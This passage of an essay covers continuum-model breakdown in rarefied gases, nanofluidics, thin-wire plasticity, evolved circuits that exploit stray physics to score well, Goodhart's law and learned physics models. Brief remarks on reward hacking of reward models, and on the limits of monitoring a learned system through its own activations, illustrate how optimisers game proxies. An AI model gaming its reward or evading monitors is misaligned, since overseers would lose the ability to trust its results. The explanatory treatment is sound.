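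The slip correction changes only the conditions at the wall. In the Knudsen layer, a region about one mean free path thick next to the wall, the stress is no longer proportional to the velocity gradient. The resulting error is small when the layer is a small part of the channel. At larger Knudsen numbers the layers from opposite walls merge, and no wall condition can make the equations accurate throughout the channel. *Physics-Based Machine Learning Closures and Wall Models for Hypersonic Transition–Continuum Boundary Layer* (Nair, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Navier–Stokes equations with the usual slip conditions fail at Knudsen numbers between about 0.1 and 10. Slip conditions are therefore enough for many purposes in the 1 µm channel but not around the vehicle at 100 km.

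### Testing every point

The Knudsen number for a whole flow depends on the length chosen to calculate it. Lockerby, Reese and Struchtrup note in *Switching Criteria for Hybrid Rarefied Gas Flow Solvers* that even in a plain channel, that length could be the channel's full height or half of it. A larger problem is that conditions vary within the flow. *A Log-Gaussian Scale-Space Limiter for Hybrid Continuum--Ballistic Gas Dynamics* (2026) constructs a smooth layer resembling a Mach 3 shock wave. The overall Knudsen number is 0.001, but a local version based on how steeply the gas's properties change reaches 0.054.

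Simulating molecules everywhere would avoid the question of where the continuum model fails, but it takes much more computing time. The usual technique is direct simulation Monte Carlo (DSMC), in which each simulated particle stands for a large group of molecules and collisions happen at random at realistic rates. Another is to solve the Boltzmann equation numerically. When Xiao and colleagues did this for gas in a shock tube, it took 1,649 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the Navier–Stokes equations. A hybrid solver uses the slower model only where the faster one fails, so it needs a test for that failure that it can apply at every point.

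The fluid solution is enough to calculate the local mean free path. Lockerby and colleagues use λ = μ√(RT)/p, where μ is the gas's viscosity, R its specific gas constant, T its temperature and p its pressure. For air at sea level this gives 51 nm, or 64 nm with a factor of about 1.25 that many authors include. *Predicting Breakdown of the Continuum Equations Under Rarefied Flow Conditions* (Boyd, 2003) reviews three breakdown parameters that compare this length, in different ways, with how steeply the gas's properties change.

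Graeme Bird, who developed DSMC, proposed the first for expanding gases:

P = (√π/2) s (λ/ρ) |dρ/dx|

Here ρ is the density, x the distance along the flow, and s the flow speed divided by the most probable speed of the molecules' random motion. P is roughly the fraction by which the density changes, for gas moving with the flow, between one collision and the next. The gradient-length Knudsen number is simpler:

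Kn_GLL = (λ/Q) |dQ/dx|

Q can be the density, temperature or speed, and solvers usually take the largest of the three results. Garcia's parameter is B = max(|τ\*|, |q\*|), where τ\* is the viscous stress divided by the pressure and q\* is a similarly scaled heat flux. These are the coefficients in the correction g₁, so B directly measures something the derivation assumed to be small.

| Parameter | Limit | Works for | Misses |
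|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's P | 0.04 | Expanding jets and rocket plumes | Gas next to a surface, slow microflows, the front of strong shocks |
| Gradient-length Kn | 0.05 | Expansions, gas next to a surface, the rear of shocks | Slow microflows, the front of strong shocks |
| Garcia's B | 0.2 | Weak shocks and the interior of strong ones | Slow microflows, the front of strong shocks |

As the gas in a jet spreads out, collisions become rare and the jet stops being in equilibrium. Molecules with large sideways velocities drift away from the axis, so the sideways temperature near the axis keeps falling, while the temperature along the jet levels off. Bird's parameter works for a jet because it compares the rate of expansion with the rate of collisions, which predicts where the two temperatures separate.

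The breakdown parameter P fails next to a surface because the gas there hardly moves. In *Predicting continuum breakdown in hypersonic viscous flows*, Wang and Boyd (2003) compared Navier–Stokes and DSMC solutions for nitrogen flowing over a sharp cone at Mach 11.3. They counted a difference of more than 5 per cent as a failure of the continuum model. Close to the surface, the Navier–Stokes density was about 70 per cent too high and the velocity 40 per cent too low, even with a slip condition. P was far below its limit there and so missed the failure, while the gradient-length number was above 0.05 and correctly indicated it.

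The gradient-length number is a poor test of the continuum model in slow flow through tiny channels. If air moves through the 1 µm channel at an average of 1 metre a second, the velocity gradient at the wall is 6 million per second, and the velocity changes by 0.4 metres a second over one mean free path. The usual form of the parameter divides this change by the speed of sound when the flow is subsonic. The result is 0.001, a fiftieth of the limit, although the flow rate differs by 40 per cent from the no-slip prediction. Garcia's parameter is also about 0.001 here.

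Researchers also disagree about the limits. Xiao and colleagues quote 0.05 for Bird's parameter and 0.1 for Garcia's, and *A hybrid numerical algorithm based on the stochastic particle Shakhov and DSMC method* (2025) describes all such criteria as empirical or semi-empirical, none of which applies to every flow. For some flows, the parameters need extra terms. Swaminathan-Gopalan, Subramaniam and Stephani (2016), in *Generalized Chapman-Enskog continuum breakdown parameters for chemically reacting flows*, simulated air flowing over a sphere at Mach 24. Chemical reactions produced steep changes in the gas's composition near the surface, which caused a form of breakdown that parameters for a single gas do not include.

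### No warning ahead of a strong shock

When argon passes through a Mach 10 shock, its density rises about 3.9-fold and its absolute temperature about 32-fold within a few mean free paths. Over that distance, the cold, fast stream mixes with hot, slower gas, and the velocity distribution is far from Maxwellian. The Chapman–Enskog expansion assumes a distribution close to Maxwellian, so it does not apply, and the Navier–Stokes equations give a shock that is much too thin.

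Boyd compared the Navier–Stokes solution for this shock with a DSMC simulation. In the DSMC solution, the gas begins to change well upstream, because some molecules from the hot side travel into the oncoming stream before they collide. In the Navier–Stokes solution, the gas stays uniform, with no gradients, stress or heat flux, until five mean free paths before the shock's centre. P, the gradient-length number and B are therefore all zero in a region where the real gas has already started to heat up and slow down.

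Lowering the limit would not help, because zero is below any limit. A better formula would not help either if it used only the Navier–Stokes solution. In that solution, the gas just ahead of the shock is identical to the undisturbed gas a kilometre away, so the formula must give the same result for both.

The parameters do rise well above their limits inside the shock, so an engineer would see that something was wrong. But a hybrid solver has to switch in the right place, and with these parameters it would switch too late. The test was most accurate in a much weaker shock, at Mach 1.55, where the equations were nearly right. There the two solutions agreed reasonably well, and the gradient-length number for temperature and the scaled heat flux only slightly exceeded their limits.

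Wang and Boyd's cone results show that the fault lies in the formula's input. When they calculated the gradient-length number from the DSMC solution, it exceeded 0.05 across the shock and out to the undisturbed stream, and breakdown did occur over most of that region. They were not seriously concerned about the missed regions, because they intended to calculate the parameter from the hybrid solution, which should improve as it ran. This improvement is plausible because, once the solver simulates particles inside the shock, hot molecules can cross the boundary and disturb the gas next to it, which may push the parameter above its limit there too. However, Boyd reports that a hybrid code using this parameter did not simulate the shock front accurately.

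An engineer who knows about the problem can extend the particle region upstream. The engineer has to determine how far from an experiment or a particle simulation, because the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't show it.

### Running the test from the other side

To remedy this, Boyd starts with particles and looks for where the fluid equations become adequate. DSMC tracks individual velocities, so it can be used to calculate properties of the velocity distribution that a fluid solution does not contain. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be a molecule's random velocity along the flow and in the two sideways directions. The average of C₁ × C₁² measures how much energy of lengthwise motion the molecules carry along the flow, and the average of C₁ × C₂² measures how much energy of sideways motion they carry in the same direction. Multiplying these averages by the density gives Q₁₁₁ and Q₁₂₂.

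The Navier–Stokes equations combine them into one heat flux. For a flow that varies in only one direction, this is justified when

Q₁₁₁ = 3Q₁₂₂ = 3Q₁₃₃

The averages roughly kept to this ratio in the Mach 1.55 shock, but in the Mach 10 shock they began to depart from it at about the point where the DSMC profiles started to rise. The test therefore detected the region that the other parameters missed. Boyd called these results promising, but they cover only two simple shocks in one gas.

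The test needs a particle simulation wherever it is used, which is the computation a hybrid solver is meant to avoid. Lockerby and colleagues similarly point out that in a steady flow, by the time a solver can switch from molecules to the fluid equations, the better molecular solution is already available. Switching saves more computation when the flow changes with time, because the solver can use the fluid equations for the rest of the run in any region that has settled down.

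The proposed criterion is the difference between the true stress and the Navier–Stokes stress, divided by the Navier–Stokes stress. Because it is a relative measure, it works in slow microflows as well as fast ones. In a channel at a Knudsen number of 0.08, it distinguished the Knudsen layers at the walls from the nearly undisturbed gas in the middle, using the true stress from a solution of a simplified Boltzmann equation. Switching in the other direction, from a fluid model to a molecular one, requires estimating the true stress by putting the fluid solution into more elaborate equations. In an ordinary channel with a constant driving force, this estimate equals the Navier–Stokes stress everywhere, so the criterion is zero even at the walls and misses the error there.

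### How hybrid solvers choose

A common procedure is to solve the fluid equations first, then use a particle method in the regions where they may be inaccurate. *An improved numerical simulation methodology for nanoparticle injection through aerodynamic lens systems* (2025) takes the larger of the overall and local Knudsen numbers and uses DSMC wherever it exceeds 0.05. The fluid solution supplies the molecules entering the DSMC region, but the DSMC results do not change the fluid solution. This is reasonable for a gas expanding into a vacuum, but with a strong shock, one-way coupling could not correct a misplaced boundary between the regions. In the more elaborate scheme of *A modular particle-continuum numerical method for hypersonic non-equilibrium gas flows* (Schwartzentruber, Scalabrin and Boyd, 2007), the boundaries move during the run and each solver updates the other's boundary conditions.

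Some recent solvers use one test for leaving a continuum model and another for returning to it. Caparello and colleagues divide the flow into cells and choose for each one among the Euler equations, a simplified Boltzmann equation and the full Boltzmann equation. A cell switches from the Euler equations to the simplified Boltzmann equation if its gradients are steep. It switches back only if the gradients are small and the velocity distribution is close to a Maxwellian. The return test is stricter because the solver then has the distribution and can check it directly.

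*An IMEX multi-level domain-decomposition method for the Boltzmann equation on unstructured meshes* (2026) also starts with the Boltzmann equation in every cell and begins switching only after the first time step. The paper varies the switching thresholds over hundreds of runs. Assigning many cells to the fluid models reduced accuracy only slightly at a Knudsen number of 0.001 but produced large errors at a Knudsen number of 1. A badly chosen threshold therefore causes the largest errors in thin gases. When switching works, it can make the calculation moderately faster. *A Realizability-Based Kinetic-Fluid Domain Decomposition Method for Single-Temperature Gas Mixtures* (2026) reports runs 2.2 to 5 times faster than the full kinetic calculation, with results close to it.

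*Local kinetic sensors for adaptive mesh and algorithm refinement* (2026) describes another approach, which uses sensors that compare the non-equilibrium part of the velocity distribution with the equilibrium part. It notes that the sensor values cannot be reconstructed from the density, velocity and temperature that a fluid calculation provides. The sensors therefore work only in solvers that already track the distribution in some form.

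Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to do the switching. Its inputs are the density, momentum and energy of the gas, their gradients, and the average time between collisions. Each training example is labelled according to the distance between a known velocity distribution and its Navier–Stokes version. They generated these distributions mathematically because examples from a single shock-tube simulation were too alike, with most of the gas moving in one direction. In the shock tube, the network closely matched the correct division between equilibrium and non-equilibrium regions, while the gradient-length number marked too little of the tube as out of equilibrium. In flow around a cylinder at Mach 5, the gradient-length number was less accurate than the network even after its limit was lowered from 0.05 to 0.01.

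The criterion is said to have no adjustable parameter, although someone still has to decide how large a distance counts as a breakdown. A more serious limitation is that the network's inputs are all fluid variables. For the shock tube and a shear layer, the comparison maps used inputs from a full Boltzmann solution, which already contained the correct gradients. If the inputs came instead from a Navier–Stokes solution of a Mach 10 shock, the network would receive values for uniform gas upstream, as any other formula would, and training cannot restore information missing from the inputs. A detector that monitors a learned system only through that system's own activations can lack necessary information in the same way.

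The network did work inside a hybrid solver, whose results for the cylinder agreed with the full calculation. But at Mach 5 and a Knudsen number of 0.01, the Navier–Stokes and Boltzmann solutions differed only slightly, so this was an easier test than a Mach 10 shock. Other researchers use machine learning to replace the failing formulas instead of detecting their failure. Song, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained networks on DSMC data to do this in *Extraction of Moment Closures for Strongly Non-Equilibrium Flows via Machine Learning*, and Shao and colleagues trained one to supply the stress and heat flux in the Navier–Stokes equations.

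### Water in channels a few nanometres wide

In a water channel 3 nanometres wide, a cube with sides one-tenth of that width holds about one molecule. Any volume that holds enough molecules for a steady average is too large to be small compared with the flow, so the usual justification for treating the water as a continuum fails.

Lydéric Bocquet and Élisabeth Charlaix argued in *Nanofluidics, from bulk to interfaces* (2010) that the Navier–Stokes equations should nonetheless describe water down to about one nanometre. Their argument concerns times instead of numbers of molecules. The viscosity formula works if the molecules rearrange much faster than the flow changes. In water, the stresses between molecules lose their memory of an earlier arrangement in about a picosecond, which we can call τ. Momentum spreads across a channel of width w in a time of about w²/ν, where ν is the viscosity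 divided by the density, or 10⁻⁶ m²/s for water. The two times are equal when

w = √(ντ) = √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹²) = 10⁻⁹ m

Momentum takes 25 picoseconds to cross a 5-nanometre channel, which is 25 times the molecular time. In a 1-nanometre channel, the two times are about equal. The Knudsen number is little help for liquids because their molecules are always in contact with their neighbours and so have no free path in the sense that gas molecules do. Measuring the flow through a channel averages over its whole length and over billions of molecular rearrangements, so having few molecules in any tiny cube is less of a problem than it seems.

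Measurements largely support this. Raviv, Laurat and Klein (2001), in *Fluidity of water confined to subnanometre films*, squeezed water between two smooth mica surfaces. The water's effective viscosity stayed within a factor of three of its ordinary value in films from about 3.5 nanometres thick down to almost nothing. This is a loose tolerance, but the viscosity of organic solvents rises without limit in films thinner than five to eight molecules. Raviv and colleagues suggest that confinement makes a solvent solidify by restricting its molecules' movement, but interferes with the hydrogen bonds that water needs to freeze. Water's behaviour in thin films is therefore poor evidence of how another liquid will behave.

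At small scales, the walls of a tube can affect the flow more than the liquid does. Secchi and colleagues (2016), in *Massive radius-dependent flow slippage in carbon nanotubes*, measured water jets emerging from single tubes. The water slipped along carbon, most of all in the narrowest tubes, but showed no slip in boron nitride tubes of almost the same crystal structure. The slip length is the distance beyond the wall at which the velocity, extended in a straight line, would reach zero. It was about 300 nanometres in a carbon tube with a radius of 15 nanometres. Slip multiplies the flow through a tube by 1 + 4b/r, where b is the slip length and r the radius, so the flow in this tube was about 81 times what it would have been without slip. The equations for the water inside the tube still held, but an engineer who used them with the usual no-slip condition would have underestimated the flow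 by that factor. The engineer could not have detected the error from the equations or the viscosity.

Whether water in a narrow gap behaves like bulk water also depends on the property being measured. The dielectric constant, which measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, is about 80 for ordinary water. In *Anomalously low dielectric constant of confined water* (2018), Fumagalli and colleagues measured it across gaps as small as 1 nanometre and found a value of only about 2 for the two or three layers of molecules nearest a wall. *In-plane dielectric constant and conductivity of confined water* (2025), by the same group, reports the response along the gap. This stayed close to the bulk value in gaps wider than a few nanometres, then rose to about 1,000 when the water was only a few molecules thick. Water in a 1-nanometre gap therefore needs two dielectric constants,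 one across the gap and one along it, which differ by a factor of hundreds, while bulk water needs only one.

A continuum formula can also give correct answers by luck. The Kelvin equation predicts the humidity at which vapour condenses in a narrow gap. It uses surface tension and the curvature of the liquid's surface, neither of which has a clear meaning for a single layer of molecules. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Capillary condensation under atomic-scale confinement*, tested the equation in gaps less than 0.4 nanometres high and found that it still agreed with experiment for mica walls. They call the agreement fortuitous. The equation should have been far off, because molecules fill the gap in whole layers that may not fit it exactly, but the walls bend slightly and smooth out the deviations. If that is right, the equation could fail in an equally narrow gap with stiffer walls.

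### Thin wires and a theory with no length in it

When someone bends or twists a metal beyond its elastic limit, it stays deformed. Classical plasticity, the standard theory of this, relates the stress at each point to the strain there and to what that piece of metal has undergone before. Take a wire of radius a and twist it by an angle k per unit of length. The shear strain at a distance r from the centre is γ = kr, and at the surface it is γₛ = ka. Adding up the twisting effect of the stress S(γ) over the cross-section gives the torque M:

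M = 2π ∫ S(γ) r² dr, from r = 0 to r = a

Replacing r by γ/k and dividing by a³ gives

M/a³ = (2π/γₛ³) ∫ S(γ) γ² dγ, from γ = 0 to γ = γₛ

The right side no longer contains the radius, so wires of the same metal should all give the same curve of M/a³ against surface strain, whatever their thickness.

Fleck, Muller, Ashby and Hutchinson (1994), in *Strain gradient plasticity*, twisted copper wires with diameters from 170 down to 12 micrometres. At the same surface strain, the torque divided by the cube of the wire's radius (M/a³) was about three times as large for the thinnest wire as for the thickest. Thickness made little difference when they stretched the wires instead, so the thin wires were not simply made of much stronger copper.

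The proposed explanation involves dislocations, the line-shaped defects whose movement lets a crystal deform permanently. Stretching strains the whole cross-section equally, but twisting strains the surface more than the centre, and the crystal needs extra dislocations to accommodate the difference. The density of these extra dislocations is roughly γₛ/(ab), where γₛ is the strain at the surface, a is the wire's radius and b is the size of one atomic step in the crystal, about 0.26 nanometres in copper. At a surface strain of 0.1, this gives 6 × 10¹³ per square metre in the thinnest wire and a fourteenth of that in the thickest. Dislocations obstruct one another, so the thin wire resists twisting more for its size. Later experiments have given different results for the size of the effect and how much of it comes from the wires' crystal grains.

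The viscosity, pressure and temperature used in the Navier–Stokes equations for a gas are enough to calculate its mean free path, which can be compared with the size of the flow. But the material constants of classical plasticity are stresses and pure numbers, which cannot be combined to give a length to compare with a wire's radius. The classical solution for a 12-micrometre wire is therefore an exact scaled-down copy of the solution for a 12-millimetre rod. An engineer can calculate how steeply the strain varies in the wire, but cannot tell from the theory whether it varies too steeply for the theory to hold.

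Fleck and colleagues added a length scale to the theory and estimated it at a few micrometres for copper by fitting their results. The ratio of this length to the radius of a twisted wire was about 0.05 for the thickest wire and 0.6 for the thinnest. But the extended theory predicts a size effect only where the strain varies from place to place. In *Sample Dimensions Influence Strength and Crystal Plasticity*, Uchic and colleagues (2004) compressed tiny nickel columns along their length, which strains them almost uniformly. Columns a few micrometres across were still stronger than larger ones. Columns that small may have too few places where new dislocations can start, which neither the classical theory nor the extended one accounts for.

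## Circuits designed by evolutionary search

A program that designs circuits by trial and error follows design rules, such as using short wires, noise margins and a clock, only if its programmers include them. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, deliberately left these rules out.

### Telling two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of identical cells. The user can set what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits specified their whole configuration. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 V for one and 0 V for the other.

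This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, which is less than 1/20,000 of the quicker tone's period. Many people thought the task impossible with 100 such cells.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, and started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string into the real chip, fed the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering strings from the current generation, and strings with higher scores were more likely to be used. Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations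 took two to three weeks.

Thompson had to adjust the score to get this far. An earlier version recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. Measuring the average voltage fixed that, but it also gave a small positive score to circuits that just copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them. He recalibrated the score so that these circuits received zero.

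The best circuit of the first generation produced a constant 5 V output. Thompson wrote that the output waveforms midway through the run would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer". After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

### Cells with no wire to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path of wires leading to the output. Only about half of the circuit lay on such a path. A program then held the outputs of randomly chosen cells constant and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making the circuit worse, including some with no path to the output. Holding one of these constant badly damaged performance, even though the output of its logic was not connected to anything.

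*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, attributes this to subtle electromagnetic coupling. Thompson had suggested coupling only as a possibility, along with interaction through the power-supply wiring. Later tests showed that the unwired cells all lie on or beside the route of a few signals whose timing is critical, so the cells probably act by slightly changing those signals' delays.

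How the circuit measures time is harder to explain. While the input is high, every part of the circuit settles into a fixed state, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output responds correctly to the pulse's length. A simulation of the same logic did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, suggest that the timing may come from stray capacitance in the chip.

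A circuit diagram shows parts that affect each other only through the wires drawn between them, because the circuit laws assume that stray charge and flux are negligible. Under that assumption, an unwired cell can't affect the output. The digital abstraction also requires voltages to settle before the next cell uses them, but Thompson's circuit had feedback loops and no clock, so its voltages did not have to settle. The score was an average voltage at one pin, so any arrangement that produced the right voltage scored the same, even if its parts interacted without wires.

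### Ten degrees, and one corner of one chip

The chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones. The circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

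He also loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the design did not transfer well to other chips of the same model either. Its performance degraded but did not vanish, so the popular claim that the circuit works on only one chip is slightly exaggerated.

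A more recent experiment had a worse outcome. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, first loaded a hand-designed oscillator into four modern chips of the same model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It did not work on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, on the third.

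### Testing on several chips at once

Thompson's remedy was to test the circuits under a wider range of conditions. According to Gordon and Bentley, he continued the search from the old final population on five chips, which he kept at the limits of conditions including temperature, supply voltage, packaging, output load and position on the chip. This produced some robustness in four cases out of five, but did not guarantee that the circuits would work under every combination of conditions within those limits.

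Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, summarise a later experiment by Thompson and Paul Layzell on the same two tones. The computer tried each candidate on four chips and used the lowest score, so a circuit that was perfect on three chips and useless on the fourth would score zero, not the 75 per cent an average would give. The search could also choose whether each cell followed a clock. The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood temperature changes, although nobody could explain exactly how it worked.

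A circuit could therefore be robust even if its design was unconventional and nobody understood it, but Thompson had to know which conditions might vary and include them in the test.

### An oscillator that was a radio

Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect transistors through a grid of electronic switches. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator made from ten transistors and no capacitors. *Evolving oscillators in silico*, a 1999 abstract from an earlier Bell Labs project, reports circuits that met their target by aliasing. They oscillated at a multiple of the wanted frequency, which the instrument registered as the wanted frequency. Layzell measured frequency with a converter that ruled this error out.

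Bird and Layzell give the score as

score = a + k (f_min/f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are its lowest and highest frequencies, all over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The ratio between f_min and f_max rewards a steady tone. The constant k makes the second term equal to 3 V for a steady signal at the target frequency. Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so Layzell had to include the amplitude a to give the search a starting point, even though this rewarded amplified noise.

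Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed outputs of only 10 to 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequencies. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. If amplitude is measured in volts, a 100-millivolt oscillator on target scores 3.10, while a 30-millivolt radio signal that stays steady and on target during the readings scores 3.03. The readings covered only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were stable enough for that long.

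The tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which a circuit diagram would normally show as no connection. A current of a tenth of a nanoamp from a stray field produces 10 millivolts across 100 million ohms, but only a tenth of a microvolt across 1,000 ohms. When someone's hand came near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

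The lumped model failed here because it assumes that nothing enters a circuit except through its terminals. The board was far smaller than the 12 km wavelength of a 25 kHz signal, so its size did not cause the failure. An engineer would normally avoid leaving a sensitive input connected only to a length of track. But the score depended only on the output signal, so it was the same whether the circuit generated that signal or received it.

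Layzell's other circuits also depended on equipment around them. Some stopped when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because it had provided a path to earth. Others oscillated until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell regard the radio as a kind of success because the search had built a sensor that nobody had specified. They argue that a simulation could hardly have done the same, because its programmer decides in advance which influences exist.

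### What the rules are for

Thompson explains that human designers work differently because nobody could design a chip by solving the equations for every piece of metal and silicon on it. Designers instead divide the chip into parts, restrict how the parts can affect each other so that the calculation becomes possible, and repeat this at higher levels.

A search that measures real circuits does not calculate how they will behave, so it does not need design rules that make circuits easier to calculate. It keeps designs that score higher, and the score does not reward following the rules. There is also no reason to expect the best-scoring designs to be conventional. Thompson and colleagues (1999) argue in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that some of these may be better than the ones they do consider.

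Researchers can reimpose design rules on the search. Gordon and Bentley describe a group in Tsukuba, Japan, that evolved logic circuits in simulation and banned all feedback. No circuit could depend on the exact timing of its gates, so the designs behaved the same way in hardware apart from a short delay. But the ban also prevented the search from finding any of the circuits that Thompson was looking for.

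### Extremal Goodhart

A score is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what someone wants. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. In the "regressional" form, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, as height is to skill at basketball. In the "extremal" form, selecting hard for the proxy moves the system into a regime where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were in ordinary cases. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that the other two forms involve proxies that don't cause the goal and people who game the proxy, respectively.

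Here is an invented example of the extremal form. A designer wants a circuit that works on every chip, but scores a million candidates on only one. Ordinary circuits make up 999,000 of them. Their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and each scores the same on other chips. The remaining 1,000 use stray effects peculiar to the test chip. Their scores on that chip have the same mean but a standard deviation of 20, and each scores only 20 on other chips. The table shows how many of each kind the designer can expect to keep at different minimum scores.

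| Minimum score | Ordinary circuits kept | Stray-effect circuits kept | Average performance on other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 60 | 158,500 | 309 | 65 |
| 80 | 1,349 | 67 | 80 |
| 90 | 32 | 23 | 62 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 6 | 24 |

Raising the minimum score to 80 helps. As the minimum rises above 80, more of the circuits that pass are of the rare kind, and those scoring over 100 perform much worse on other chips than circuits chosen at random.

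The designer would have had little warning, because the correlation between a circuit's score and its performance on other chips is 0.99 across all million circuits. Testing 100 random circuits on a second chip would show perfect agreement nine times out of ten, since a sample that small usually contains none of the rare kind. But testing the half-dozen top scorers there would expose the problem.

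*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a more general model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the harm is slight. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the top scores. The stray-effect circuits correspond to those large errors. A similar reversal can occur when developers train a language model too hard against a reward model, a network that scores the language model's outputs.

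The radio fits this pattern well, since Layzell wanted an oscillator and got something else. Thompson's circuit fits only if the goal included working elsewhere. He set out to see what a search could do with the physics of one piece of silicon, and the score suited that purpose.

### Radio-frequency chips scored by field simulation

A search can leave the lumped regime without harm if it scores designs with a model that is still valid there. Radio-frequency chips contain metal structures that filter, combine and match signals at tens of gigahertz. Designers traditionally assemble them from standard inductors, capacitors and transmission lines. In 2024, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton described a way to design these structures with deep learning, without a standard template. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites their later chips, which include power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz and, from 2026,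 low-noise amplifiers.

*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) describes structures that look like QR codes. Each is a grid of 18 by 18 tiles that a genetic algorithm fills with metal or leaves empty. Some tiles touch only at their corners, and some form isolated islands. A full-wave simulation then checks the result by solving Maxwell's equations for the whole layout. This includes the fields between unconnected pieces of metal, so a design that relies on them gets credit only for effects that the physics supports.

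Full-wave simulation is slow, so many searches use a faster substitute. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) notes that neural networks could predict a layout's behaviour orders of magnitude faster. A search scored by such a network can drift towards layouts whose behaviour the network predicts wrongly, but a final check against the full simulation catches them.

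Human designers struggle to understand these layouts or to repair one that misses its specification. Zhou and Sengupta gave 22 layouts, including random and hand-drawn ones, to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, and asked it to describe each as an equivalent circuit. It identified the connections correctly every time. For the eight layouts designed by the genetic algorithm, it predicted features at frequencies about 16 per cent too low, mostly because of errors in the circuits it proposed rather than in its arithmetic. It still improved all seven faulty designs it was given and brought five within specification, changing at most twelve tiles and using at most five simulations per design. An approximate circuit is therefore good enough for suggesting a repair if the result is checked with a more accurate model.

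Even when a field solver works correctly, its results can be wrong if the simulated geometry is wrong. Zhou and Sengupta found that some reference values they had given the model overstated losses by a factor of 1.4 to 2, because they had simulated those shapes over a narrow strip of grounded metal instead of the full ground plane.

### Impossible currents

When the score comes from a simulator, a search can also exploit the simulator's errors. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits using SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. Gordon and Bentley report that these circuits could not be built because they relied on behaviour that real components can't reproduce, such as extremely high currents. Human designers rarely run into this problem because they would not design a circuit that burns out its transistors. The simulations also assumed a temperature of 27 °C, so circuits scored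 no higher for working at other temperatures.

Adrian Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem with networks of transistors, where circuits evolved in hardware sometimes failed in simulation. So they tested some members of each generation on the chip and others in the simulator, which favours designs that work in both.

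## Learned models of physical systems outside their training data

Thompson's search tested each circuit only on his own bench, and some circuits failed when he moved them. A neural network that predicts a physical system depends in a similar way on its training examples. Physics is a good place to study this dependence because researchers can check the network's predictions against measurements or an accepted theory, and can retrain it without chosen examples.

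### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to several days. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional forecasting model.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether such a network can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. They chose FourCastNet, which needed little enough computing power to train from scratch 25 times. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as a cyclone strengthens. Average air pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). In ERA5, a central pressure below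 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 and above, and they counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5.

The researchers made five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each version, each network starting from different random values. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
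| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Every moment with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed, also a quarter | Stalled near 980 hPa |
| The same, for the western Pacific only | Well below 970 hPa for many western Pacific storms |
| The same, for the North Atlantic only | Well below 970 hPa for many North Atlantic storms |

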